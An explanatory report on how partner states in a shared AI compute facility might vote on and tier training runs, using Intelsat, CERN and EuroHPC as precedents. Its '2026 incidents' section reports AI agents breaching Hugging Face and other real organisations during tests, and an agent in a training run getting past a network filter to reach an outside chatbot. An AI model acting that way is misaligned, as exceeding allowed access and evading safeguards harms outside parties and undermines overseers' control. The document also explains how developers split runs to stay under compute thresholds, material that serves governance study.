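# Voting and Veto Rules for Approving Workloads in Shared International AI Compute

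## What partners in a shared AI compute facility would vote on

A shared AI compute facility is a data centre, or a group of data centres, that several states pay for and run together. Developers use its specialised chips to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well, and later to test the models and run them for users. Any job on the chips is a workload. A workload that creates or changes weights is a training run, and engineers usually state its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Several researchers have proposed that states pool their chips like this so that no partner could train a dangerous system without the others' consent. The partners would then need rules for how many of them must agree before a workload starts and how many can stop it.

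As far as is publicly known, no jointly controlled facility exists at the frontier, where developers train the most capable models, and no government has announced negotiations to build one. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wrote that no international governance organisation operated a frontier project, and neither did any national government, at least publicly. In January 2026, the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) still listed talks between the United States and other countries as a future step. Rules for such a facility therefore exist only as proposals, and the evidence on how these rules work comes from organisations that run other things, like satellites and particle accelerators.

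### Why states would tie their own hands

Governments would share compute because they distrust one another. Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, and a state that built it alone might be able to dictate to everybody else. A government worried about this can agree to give up the power to train the most capable systems by itself if the others do the same. Forethought also sees a benefit in how a joint project could control the pace of development. With even a short monopoly on frontier training, the project could slow down without being overtaken, and a pause of a few months at the right moment might be very valuable.

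The trade only works if big training runs have to go through the shared machines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that such runs are hard to hide because they need huge, expensive sites and chips from a handful of suppliers. He thought a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4, was possible by 2030, and expected it to need tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power. He said the argument would be weaker if, for example, algorithms improved greatly or training were spread over many sites.

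The proposals also commit members to limits on AI training outside the facility, and Forethought gives two versions of that commitment. In the summary of its plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project. In the draft treaty at the end, a member may still train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP elsewhere if the project approves and inspectors can check that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Under the looser version, partners would also vote on workloads that run on computers outside the facility.

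Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that ran the global satellite communications system. The United States, its Five Eyes intelligence allies and a few countries that the chip supply chain depends on would found a joint project and hire AI companies to do the development. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would bring frontier training together at heavily secured sites. Other writers have suggested a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that 23 mostly European states run together. A United Nations project would be the most inclusive option, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and more likely to stall in the Security Council.

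Bostrom doubts that idealised UN-style projects would come about in time. The people who now hold power and money may not expect to benefit from them, treaties can take years, and international organisations are often slow and may be unable to run a competitive AI project. Under his alternative, open global investment, one or more companies regulated by the host government would develop AI, and investors and governments worldwide could buy their shares. This model uses existing property law, and he notes that it roughly resembles the present situation.

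Bostrom's model gives the host government nearly all the power to stop a dangerous run, since it could vet or shut down development. Other governments could use their shares, domestic regulation, diplomacy, sometimes a lawsuit, and, as a last resort, seizure of the data centres on their soil. Bostrom also suggests a stronger mechanism, in which some number of key-holders from a larger group could disable the hardware remotely. That is a vote on halting, and it brings back the drafting problem that the investment model was supposed to avoid.

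Forethought tentatively prefers a joint project to the alternatives. It concedes that a joint project would be more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure than a purely American one, and that it would concentrate more power than regulated private companies would.

### From request to finished model

Belfield worked out a sequence of steps for national regulators who supervise companies. The same steps apply to a shared facility, with the major difference that a group of governments takes the regulator's place.

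To request chips, a partner state or a company under contract describes how much computing the workload needs, what the model will probably be able to do, how the operators will protect the weights from theft, and what tests they plan. Belfield suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, of the kind already required for nuclear power plants. A technical panel, a group of experts who assess the risk before or instead of a vote by states, checks the request. The partners then vote, and the workload starts if it reaches the approval threshold, the votes or number of partners it needs.

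A large training run takes months, and the partners need to know throughout that the chips are doing only the approved job. Belfield describes one way to check, which is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with something undeclared. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, without seeing the computation. Tests on the half-trained model may also reveal an ability that nobody predicted. The partners then have to decide whether to stop the run. The halt threshold is the votes or number of partners needed to stop a workload already running. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, as a guard against the United States taking over the project once it had produced AGI.

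A training run produces a file of weights, and a partner that takes the file has much less need of the facility. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founding member a part, so that decrypting the whole would require two thirds of the founders. Deploying the model is a separate workload and may need its own vote.

Forethought's list of major decisions, which need a two-thirds majority, includes the choice of AI company, limits on the values the developers build into the model, deployment, and the release of weights. It doesn't include the start of a training run. The list isn't presented as complete, but on a plain reading an ordinary majority would be enough to approve a run, and the United States would hold that majority by itself.

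### One threshold, two kinds of mistake

Partners who vote before a training run have to predict how risky it will be. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release. Belfield explains that this is why governments have used the size of a run as a stand-in for its risk. Partners will therefore sometimes approve a run that turns out to be dangerous or refuse one that would have been safe. A rule that makes approval harder reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

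The threshold also determines how many partners it takes to block a proposal. If six of nine partners must agree, four can block, because the remaining five are one vote short. With *n* equal partners and a threshold of *k*, the blocking minority (the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal) is *n* − *k* + 1. If all nine must agree, the blocking minority is one, so every partner has a veto.

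Some invented numbers show how steep the trade between the errors is. Suppose each of nine partners judges every proposal separately. Each votes yes to a safe run nine times in ten, and yes to a dangerous one four times in ten. The binomial formula gives the rest:

| Yes votes needed, of 9 | Partners needed to block | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 26.7% | 0.1% |
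| 6 | 4 | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.4% | 22.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.03% | 61.3% |

Requiring seven votes instead of five seems worthwhile. Going from eight to nine lowers the rate of dangerous approvals by about a third of a percentage point, but raises the rate of safe refusals by almost 39 points. That could still be justified if a dangerous run would be a catastrophe, but the facility would probably get little done.

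The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that partners judge separately. Real partners would read the same panel report, and allies tend to vote together. If all nine copied one assessment with the same error rates, every rule in the table would approve 40% of dangerous runs and refuse 10% of safe ones, whatever its threshold. A high threshold improves safety to the extent that partners can judge risk for themselves, and a small state without AI experts may not be able to.

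Partners may also hold unequal votes, usually in proportion to what they contribute or use. In an invented nine-partner facility with 100 votes, A has 40, B has 20, C and D have 10 each, and E, F, G, H and I have 4 each. A is also the host state, meaning that the machines are on its territory. If approval takes 67 votes, 34 can block a run. A therefore has a veto even if the treaty never mentions one, while blocking a run without A takes at least three other partners, for instance B, C and E.

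With a threshold of 51 votes, no single partner has a veto. A and B can approve a run together, and so can everyone except A. A gains a veto when the threshold reaches 61, B at 81, C and D at 91, and the five small partners at 97. If each partner instead had one vote and approval took six of the nine, E, F, G and H could together block a run. Those four pay for 16% of the machines if the weighted votes track contributions. As host, A also has an advantage that these vote counts don't measure, which is that its police can enter the building.

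### Paralysis, and consent for sale

A partner may vote wrongly by honest mistake, but it can also vote in bad faith, or at least for reasons unrelated to the risk of the run. It might refuse workload after workload until the facility is useless, which would benefit a state with a secret programme of its own. It might also act as a holdout, withholding consent to win something else even though it has no objection to the run.

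A NATO member has blocked one proposal because of a dispute over something else. NATO decides by consensus, so a proposal passes if no member formally objects (unanimity is stricter and needs a yes from everyone entitled to vote). *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recounts that in March 2011 Turkey wanted NATO to take full control of the military campaign in Libya, partly to restrain France. France insisted on keeping political control outside the alliance, and Turkey blocked NATO's operational planning.

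Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, weigh decision costs against exploitation costs. The notes to a forum post, *lit review of some international organisations*, quote the central passages. Unanimity protects every state, because nothing passes unless it leaves them all better off, but it raises decision costs in two ways. Many decisions would help the group as a whole but hurt one or two members, and these need side payments that are hard to arrange. Any state can also demand payment for its consent, whether or not it gains from the decision.

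Under majority rule, partners don't need to win over losers or holdouts because they can outvote them, but this creates exploitation costs. For example, if a workload benefits five partners by one unit each and harms the other four by four units each, the five can approve it even though the group ends up eleven units worse off. Raising the voting threshold lowers exploitation costs but increases decision costs.

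This scheme fits dangerous training runs imperfectly. Unanimity protects the states that have votes, but a dangerous system could harm states that don't. The scheme also compares each decision with the status quo, which may change even if the partners refuse a run. If somebody performs the run outside the facility, gridlock hasn't prevented it. In ordinary bargaining, paying a reluctant state to agree only adds expense. But if the state is reluctant because the run is dangerous, the payment leads the partners to approve a run they were right to refuse.

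*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article on the political science site The Loop, treats the power to block decisions and ask for concessions as a protection for weak states that powerful ones would otherwise ignore. Such bargaining seems fair when partners disagree about who gets chip time, but it is much harder to defend when they disagree about whether a run is safe. A single vote on a workload can easily mix the two issues.

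Posner and Sykes conclude that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory in some way, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than great-power politics. They suggest quadratic voting, in which voters buy extra votes at a rising price, but admit it may be too unusual to adopt soon. It also looks like a poor fit for a facility whose richest partner is the host.

### What other organisations chose

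Blake and Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. Roughly 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. These shares come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that drew much of its information from conversations with language models, though these figures trace back to Blake and Payton's dataset.

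In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation with about five founders has around a 50% chance of choosing unanimity. That chance falls to about 25% with fifteen founders and close to zero with more than forty. A focus on security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Being a development bank or fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 points, because these organisations can't function without the members that provide the money. A shared compute facility would have few founders, a security purpose and one or two members paying for most of it, so precedent favours both unanimity and weighted voting.

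These figures show which rules founders were willing to sign, not how well those rules worked. Unanimity's popularity has a theoretical explanation. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models states that nobody can force to follow a collective decision, and finds unanimity the best rule under a wide range of conditions. A facility with working kill switches would differ from this model because the partners could physically enforce a refusal. In a survey of about 1,000 delegates from some 50 organisations, summarised by Forethought, consensus rules were associated with lower ratings for solving problems.

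Blake and Payton argue that the voting threshold matters even where formal votes are rare, because members bargain knowing how a vote would go. At the Inter-American Development Bank, where most decisions pass by consensus, loan proposals have been dropped because they would have lost a formal vote.

Their dataset records only the rule for regular business in each organisation's highest body, but many organisations have several rules. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, decides procedural questions in its council by simple majority. Matters of substance need two thirds of the council plus a majority in each of four groups of states, and sharing out the benefits requires unanimity. Posner and Sykes think it makes sense to have stricter rules for some decisions, because the more a decision is purely about who gets what, the greater the risk that a majority will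 take too much for itself, and the less anyone loses if the decision stalls.

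## Sorting workloads by who must approve them

Partners must decide which workloads come to a vote before they can choose a voting threshold. A busy facility would run far too many for governments to consider each one. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin would have capacity for over 225 runs of that size a month. A council that approved each one separately would vote seven or eight times a day. Large final training runs are also only part of the load. They account for a minority of what developers spend on computing for research, according to a March 2026 headline in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing.

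Belfield wants national regulators to match their oversight to the risk, so that they don't slow down low-risk runs. He compares advance approval of frontier runs to the approval that some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already need. Most laboratory work needs no such approval, and most work in a shared facility shouldn't need it either.

### Three tiers and a test

A drafter can sort workloads into three tiers. In the routine tier, the operator starts each job under standing rules the partners have already agreed on, and logs it. In the panel tier, the technical panel must approve the job. In the council tier, the partner states vote on it.

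The test that assigns a job to a tier must rely on facts the operator can check before the job starts. The table gives one possible test. Its numbers are invented, except for 10²⁷ FLOP, which comes from Forethought's draft treaty.

| Tier | Total training compute of the model | What the system can reach while it runs | What the model has shown in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Below 10²⁵ FLOP | Only its own machines | Nothing close to a listed ability |
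| Panel | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Tools or a network, behind barriers that the panel has checked | Signs of a listed ability |
| Council | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Outside systems | A listed ability |

The partners would write the list of abilities in advance. It might include helping someone build a biological weapon or doing AI research without human involvement. A job belongs in the highest tier that any column gives it, so even a job involving a small model goes to the council if the model has a listed ability.

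Much of this follows *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which is about a project run by the US government alone. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability from a fixed list. She also wants a wide gap between the level of ability that staff must report and the level at which the project must stop, which is why, in the table, mere signs of an ability go to the panel.

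In her project, a board of technical experts would have binding authority, granted by Congress, to approve or refuse the training of new models and the expansion of a system's permissions. There is no council of states. The main argument for adding a council tier is that an international panel would have no single legislature behind it, and partners might not accept its clearance of a run that frightened them. The argument for keeping the tier small is that government delegates know less about the risk than the panel does and have more reasons to bargain over it.

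### Where the line in FLOP falls

Size is the most convenient way to sort workloads because the operator knows it before a run starts and can express it as one number. Belfield reports that 10²⁶ FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny by 2024, and that governments intended to raise it over time so that it covered only a few systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that threshold to require companies to notify the government of their plans and share test results. It didn't let the government refuse a run, and the requirements ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

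Forethought's treaty goes further by requiring members to get approval above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold well above any known training run when the draft came out in January 2026. Even in July, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, estimates that training it took nearly 10²⁷ operations. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the Times based its numbers on Epoch AI's estimates.

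If the estimate is right, Astra fell just under the threshold, and a member could have trained it without approval. OpenAI calls the model state-of-the-art in cybersecurity. A threshold that looked high in January could therefore have narrowly failed to cover the model that the partners would most have wanted to discuss by September.

The estimate could easily be wrong by more than that margin, because companies don't publish the details. Epoch AI gives a range of 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and when a developer discloses too little, it estimates the figure from the model's test scores. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10²⁷ operations before June 2027, it chose to settle the question by the developer's own statement, then Epoch AI's estimate, then the advice of experts. A treaty that relied first on the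 developer's statement would depend on the party with the most reason to hide the true figure.

This problem mostly disappears inside the facility, since the operator can count chips and hours. The treaty would still have to define what counts as an operation, because chips do more operations per second on less precise numbers. That is why Lee specifies 16-bit precision for his estimates.

### Why a fixed line goes stale

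Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be a tenth the size of the largest run in about 17 months. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A council facing that many cases would want to raise the threshold.

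Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computing needed for any given level of ability. If the amount fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.1×10²⁶ in 2028 and would be just as dangerous. The same paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

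Forethought's draft would let the organisation change the threshold above which runs need approval as it learns more about AI capabilities and as algorithms improve. It doesn't specify the majority needed for a change. The draft's list of major decisions includes treaty amendments but not changes to the threshold, so the United States, with its 52% of the vote, could apparently raise it alone until none of its own runs needed approval. A drafter could require as many votes to raise the threshold as to approve a run above it, and fewer votes to lower it. The threshold could also expire every year and fall back to a lower one unless the partners renewed it, so that inaction made the rule stricter.

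Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Effective compute means raw operations adjusted for better algorithms. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, effective compute doubles about every five months and grows sixfold about every thirteen. Better algorithms would shorten both intervals.

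This kind of trigger doesn't become outdated in the same way, but it's harder to measure. Somebody has to estimate how much better this year's algorithms are, and a partner that wanted to avoid a vote would argue for a low figure. It seems better to let the panel make that estimate and keep a raw FLOP threshold as a backstop that nobody can dispute.

### Ways to stay under it

If runs above 10²⁷ FLOP need a vote, a developer can avoid one by splitting a run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP into four jobs of 7.5×10²⁶. The jobs can run in sequence, with the developer saving the weights before each job reaches the limit and starting the next job from them. They can also run in parallel, each training a copy of the model on different data and periodically merging its changes with the others.

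*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring, and describes a developer spreading parallel jobs across several cloud providers. Monitoring how much data the machines exchange, and with which addresses, might reveal this, but it is difficult if the providers don't share information. Developers can also make the pattern harder to detect by synchronising the machines less often. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the Internet, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and the interval could have been longer.

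A counting rule should add up the operations of all the jobs that contributed to a model's weights, which is easier in a shared facility because one operator sees every job on the site. The table's size column therefore refers to the model's total training compute. The rule is much weaker if a partner does half of the work in its own data centres.

*The Closing Window* (2026) says training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size, which would make chip tracking more intrusive. Governments could also ask Internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious traffic, although competent adversaries might hide it. A council can't do much of this through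 a voting rule, so the approval system would depend on inspections outside the shared facility.

The second condition fails in more ordinary ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing of the original run. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, that means less than 10²⁵ FLOP, or under half of what GPT-4's training took. Developers can also get similar abilities with much less computing through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Or they can improve a finished model's results without extra training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any duty to inference, the running of a finished model.

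The counting rule covers fine-tuning, but it would send every minor adjustment of a frontier model to the council. The council could avoid this by approving a run together with a defined set of follow-up jobs, which the panel would then clear. Distillation is harder to handle. If the rule counts the larger model's compute, it may also cover any small model trained on text that a large one wrote, and a lot of text now comes from AI. If it doesn't, a partner could easily use distillation to get around the rule. One compromise is to count the larger model's compute only when the developer deliberately collected its output for training.

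Even within one company, the size of a training run can be a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, not counting experiments. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen for finding potentially capable models but don't govern what happens after training. In the three-tier test, a job's size can therefore move it to a higher tier but can never exempt it from the other columns.

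### The 2026 incidents

Several incidents in 2026 involved jobs that a size test would have sent to the routine tier. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, describes two AI systems that "went rogue" during testing. OpenAI published its own account in August, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency reported.

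An evaluation uses no training compute because it creates no weights. The danger in these cases came from a capable system that could reach computers outside the test. A model can also reach outside computers during training, because developers now do much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks on a computer and the training process rewards success. In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to its report, which the Press Trust of India covered.

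After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it's allowed to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president calling Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, so the model trained on more chips did better on this test.

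That result comes from the company selling the model, and a government test suggested the opposite. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which model is safer. But a panel that relied on only one of them would have reached a confident conclusion, which is a good reason to let the panel commission its own tests instead of accepting the developer's.

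The table's reach column is meant to address this hazard. Before an agent runs with tools or a network connection, in evaluations as well as training, the panel checks that the barriers around it work. Hastings-Woodhouse's board, with its power over system permissions, would do something similar.

The council should not vote on every evaluation of whether a model is dangerous. Partners need these evaluations, and a state that wanted a particular run to continue could vote against the test that might end it. Only a test that deliberately interacts with outside systems should need the states' consent.

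### How CERN and EuroHPC share out their machines

States already run expensive machines together without voting on each use. At CERN, a team that wants to use the Large Hadron Collider submits a proposal to a committee of scientists, the LHC Experiments Committee. Similar committees review proposals for the older accelerators. Each committee examines the physics and feasibility, then makes a recommendation to the Research Board, which the Director-General chairs and which decides whether to approve the experiment. The CERN Council, where each member state has one vote, sets the overall programme and budget. CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from work for military requirements, so states don't have to vote on such work case by case.

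CERN has even used experts to assess a possible catastrophe. Before its collider started in 2008, some people feared that it might create dangerous black holes. Five physicists, most of them from CERN, assessed the risk and found no danger. The Scientific Policy Committee, made up of outside scientists who advise the Council, reviewed and endorsed their report, though some critics still went to court. This process is a reasonable model for an AI panel, except that the operator's own staff shouldn't write the assessment when the operator's host stands to gain from the run.

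Partners in an AI facility might trust a panel less than CERN's members trust theirs, because they would worry that giving compute to another state could make their own weaker. A team rejected at CERN gets no beam time, but no member state becomes weaker because another state's physicists got it.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is closer in hardware. It buys supercomputers with European states, and researchers use them for AI and other work. Under its 2021 regulation, the European Union holds half of the votes on the governing board and the participating states share the other half. Many decisions need 75% of all votes. The Union can therefore block such a decision alone, and states can block it if they together hold more than half of the states' share.

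The board sets the conditions of access and lets others select the projects. Machine time is shared roughly in proportion to funding. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, EuroHPC allocates half of the time, and the countries that jointly paid for the machine divide the other half according to their contributions. Researchers apply for EuroHPC's half through open calls. Large requests go through scientific peer review, while small ones for testing code get only a technical check. EuroHPC sorts jobs by size to ration scarce machine time, not to catch dangerous jobs.

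An AI facility could copy the division of time, which would keep disputes about fairness out of the safety vote. But a partner's share can't include a right to run any job it likes, so jobs on that share need to go through the same tiers as everything else. Suppose the nine-partner facility could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months using all of its chips, and each partner's share of time equals its share of votes. E, with 4%, could use about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP in a year, nearly eight times the compute used to train GPT-4. A, with 40%, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on its own time in seven and a half months.

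### Who may move a workload up

The operator will sometimes put a job in the wrong tier, so someone has to be able to move it to a higher one. The panel is an obvious choice. Partner states will also want this power, since a state that distrusts the panel will insist on having a way to object.

The effect of that power depends on the holder's votes. Suppose the council tier requires 67 of the 100 votes, which gives A a veto there. If any partner can call up any job, A can veto any job in the facility, including work that the tiers were supposed to keep away from politics. E can only delay jobs by calling them up on its own, but that may be enough for a holdout. If the council meets once a month and E calls up every job, the facility does almost nothing until E gets what it wants.

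A drafter could limit the number of calls. If each of the nine partners had three a year, they could make at most 27 in total, or about one a fortnight, which a council could handle. A partner that had used up its calls could still object if the panel or two other partners agreed. The caller should also have to say which column of the test it thinks the operator got wrong, and the panel should reply within days. Small states without AI experts would need help from the panel's staff to do this, or the requirement would block their objections as well as those of holdouts.

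A limit on calls doesn't remove A's veto, since A would save its three calls for the jobs that matter. To remove it, the council could let a job that the panel has cleared go ahead unless at least three partners, with at least 34 votes in total, voted against it. A would then need two allies to block a job. This weakens the council as a check on the panel, so the rule should apply only to jobs that a partner has called up, not to those that reached the council through the test. Stopping a job after it has started is a separate power with its own threshold.

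Staff may notice a problem before any government does. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative speaking for complainants to keep them anonymous. Her model for emergencies is CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. In CRITIC's first year, the delivery time fell from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

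Having a single sender keeps out noise, but that sender can also suppress a warning. In a shared facility the operator is the wrong body for that role, especially if many of its staff come from the host state. Its staff could also put a job in too low a tier, for instance by describing a frontier run as a batch of small experiments, and the other partners would not know to call it up. Every partner therefore needs to see the log of routine jobs, and the panel needs to check some of them at random against what the chips did.

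## Weighting votes by contribution: Intelsat

Partners who pay for most of the machines will probably insist on most of the votes on workloads. States have tried weighting votes by contribution in the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which from 1964 ran the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. The United States was far enough ahead technically to have built the system alone.

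Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat was negotiated. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they didn't have the technology, and bargained as a bloc with the Americans. The United States kept the talks away from the United Nations, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. It also insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. In August 1964 governments signed an interim agreement and promised to negotiate a permanent one.

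### The votes in 1964

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the treaty and a contract called the Special Agreement, whose annex lists quotas for 19 countries. A member's quota was the percentage of the building costs it paid and the percentage of the satellites it owned. Under Article V of the treaty, the quota was also the member's number of votes.

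| Member | Quota and votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 |

The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company created by Congress for the purpose, paid the American quota and cast the American votes. A seat on the members' committee required a quota of at least 1.5%, but smaller members could pool their quotas to get one.

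The annex lists the American share as 61.0%, and its quotas add up to exactly 100. Some accounts, including Forethought's, give 60.1%, but that is inconsistent with the minimum American share of 50.5% that Forethought also gives. Newcomers could take at most 17% in total, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so the United States would always keep at least 83% of its original quota. That comes to 50.6% if it started from 61.0%, but only 49.9% if it started from 60.1%.

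According to the US government's negotiating papers for the permanent agreement, the quotas were based on a forecast of how much long-distance telephone traffic in 1968 would be suitable for satellites. The forecast included domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. By 1967 the Americans were already predicting a substantial mismatch between the quotas and actual use. Partners in an AI facility would have at least as much trouble forecasting who will use the chips.

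### Ordinary matters and the fourteen exceptions

The committee was supposed to aim for unanimity. If it failed, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Article V listed fourteen matters on which the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member. The United States held 61 votes in 1964, so these matters needed at least 73.5.

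The list covered the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. It also covered newcomers' quotas, extra contributions from members, withdrawals, the committee's rules of procedure, and proposals to amend the Special Agreement. Comsat both managed the system and voted in the committee, but its management fee was on the list, so it couldn't set its own pay.

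Intelsat's closest equivalent to approving a workload was approving an earth station, the ground equipment a country needed to use the satellites. General standards for earth stations were among the fourteen matters, but approving a particular station was not. Under the Special Agreement, the committee could rule on an application even if it had never agreed on any standards. The rules as written therefore let the United States admit or refuse any station alone. A compute agreement that listed safety standards as a major decision, but not individual training runs, would have the same gap.

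For four of the fourteen matters (the type of satellite, budget categories, contracts and launches), the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the committee hadn't decided within sixty days. The lower margin applied only to the first experimental satellites and the basic global system, which the members had already agreed to build in Article I.

The margin of 8.5 was convenient for the United States because Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes (3.75, 2.75 and 2.0). The fifteen European members held the other 30.5 non-US votes. The table shows the votes when the agreement opened for signature, assuming every member was represented on the committee.

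| Decision | Votes needed | Could the US pass it alone? | Could the US block it alone? | Could a united Europe block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | Majority of votes cast | Yes | Yes | No |
| The fourteen listed matters | 73.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four of the fourteen, after sixty days | 69.5 | No | Yes | No |

To block a listed matter in the first sixty days, the other members had to withhold more than 26.5 of their 39 votes. Britain, France and West Germany together had only 20.6. Europe could block a matter by voting together, but not if it lost 4 or more votes, so Britain, France or West Germany could each break the block by defecting. After sixty days, even a united Europe needed Canada, Australia or Japan to join it.

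The choice of satellite was the early decision the Americans cared about most. They wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same spot on the ground and need cheaper earth stations, because they hoped to reach developing countries. Forethought reports that they got the satellites they wanted. Under Article V, European governments could have delayed that choice for at most sixty days, and only if they acted together.

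### What happened to these numbers as members joined

The 12.5 and 8.5 margins were fixed, but every founder's quota shrank as newcomers arrived. This gradually removed the Europeans' ability to block. If newcomers hold a fraction *x* of the votes, the United States holds 61(1 − *x*) and Europe holds 30.5(1 − *x*). Everyone outside Europe can then pass a listed matter as soon as

100 − 30.5(1 − *x*) ≥ 61(1 − *x*) + 12.5

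which happens when *x* reaches about 4.4%. Once newcomers had that much, Europe needed some of them on its side, even in the first sixty days. At the full 17%, it would have held 25.3 votes when it took more than 36.9 to block. Canada, Australia and Japan lost their special position too, since their combined share dropped below 8.5 with the first newcomer.

Members' votes could also change with their contributions. The members expected the system to cost $200 million. If the committee called for more, a member could decline to pay, others could cover its part, and the quotas would change to match. Such changes would matter more for an AI facility, which would have to keep buying newer chips. In its plan, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and few governments could keep paying their share of that.

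Suppose the nine-partner facility has to double its total investment, and only A and B can pay, which they do in proportion to their existing shares. A goes from 40 votes to 53.3 and B from 20 to 26.7, while C and D fall to 5 each and the five small partners to 2 each. A can now pass every ordinary decision alone, although nobody has voted to change the voting rules. A drafter could prevent this by fixing each partner's votes at the start, or by giving partners chip time instead of votes for extra money.

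### The quorum and the manager

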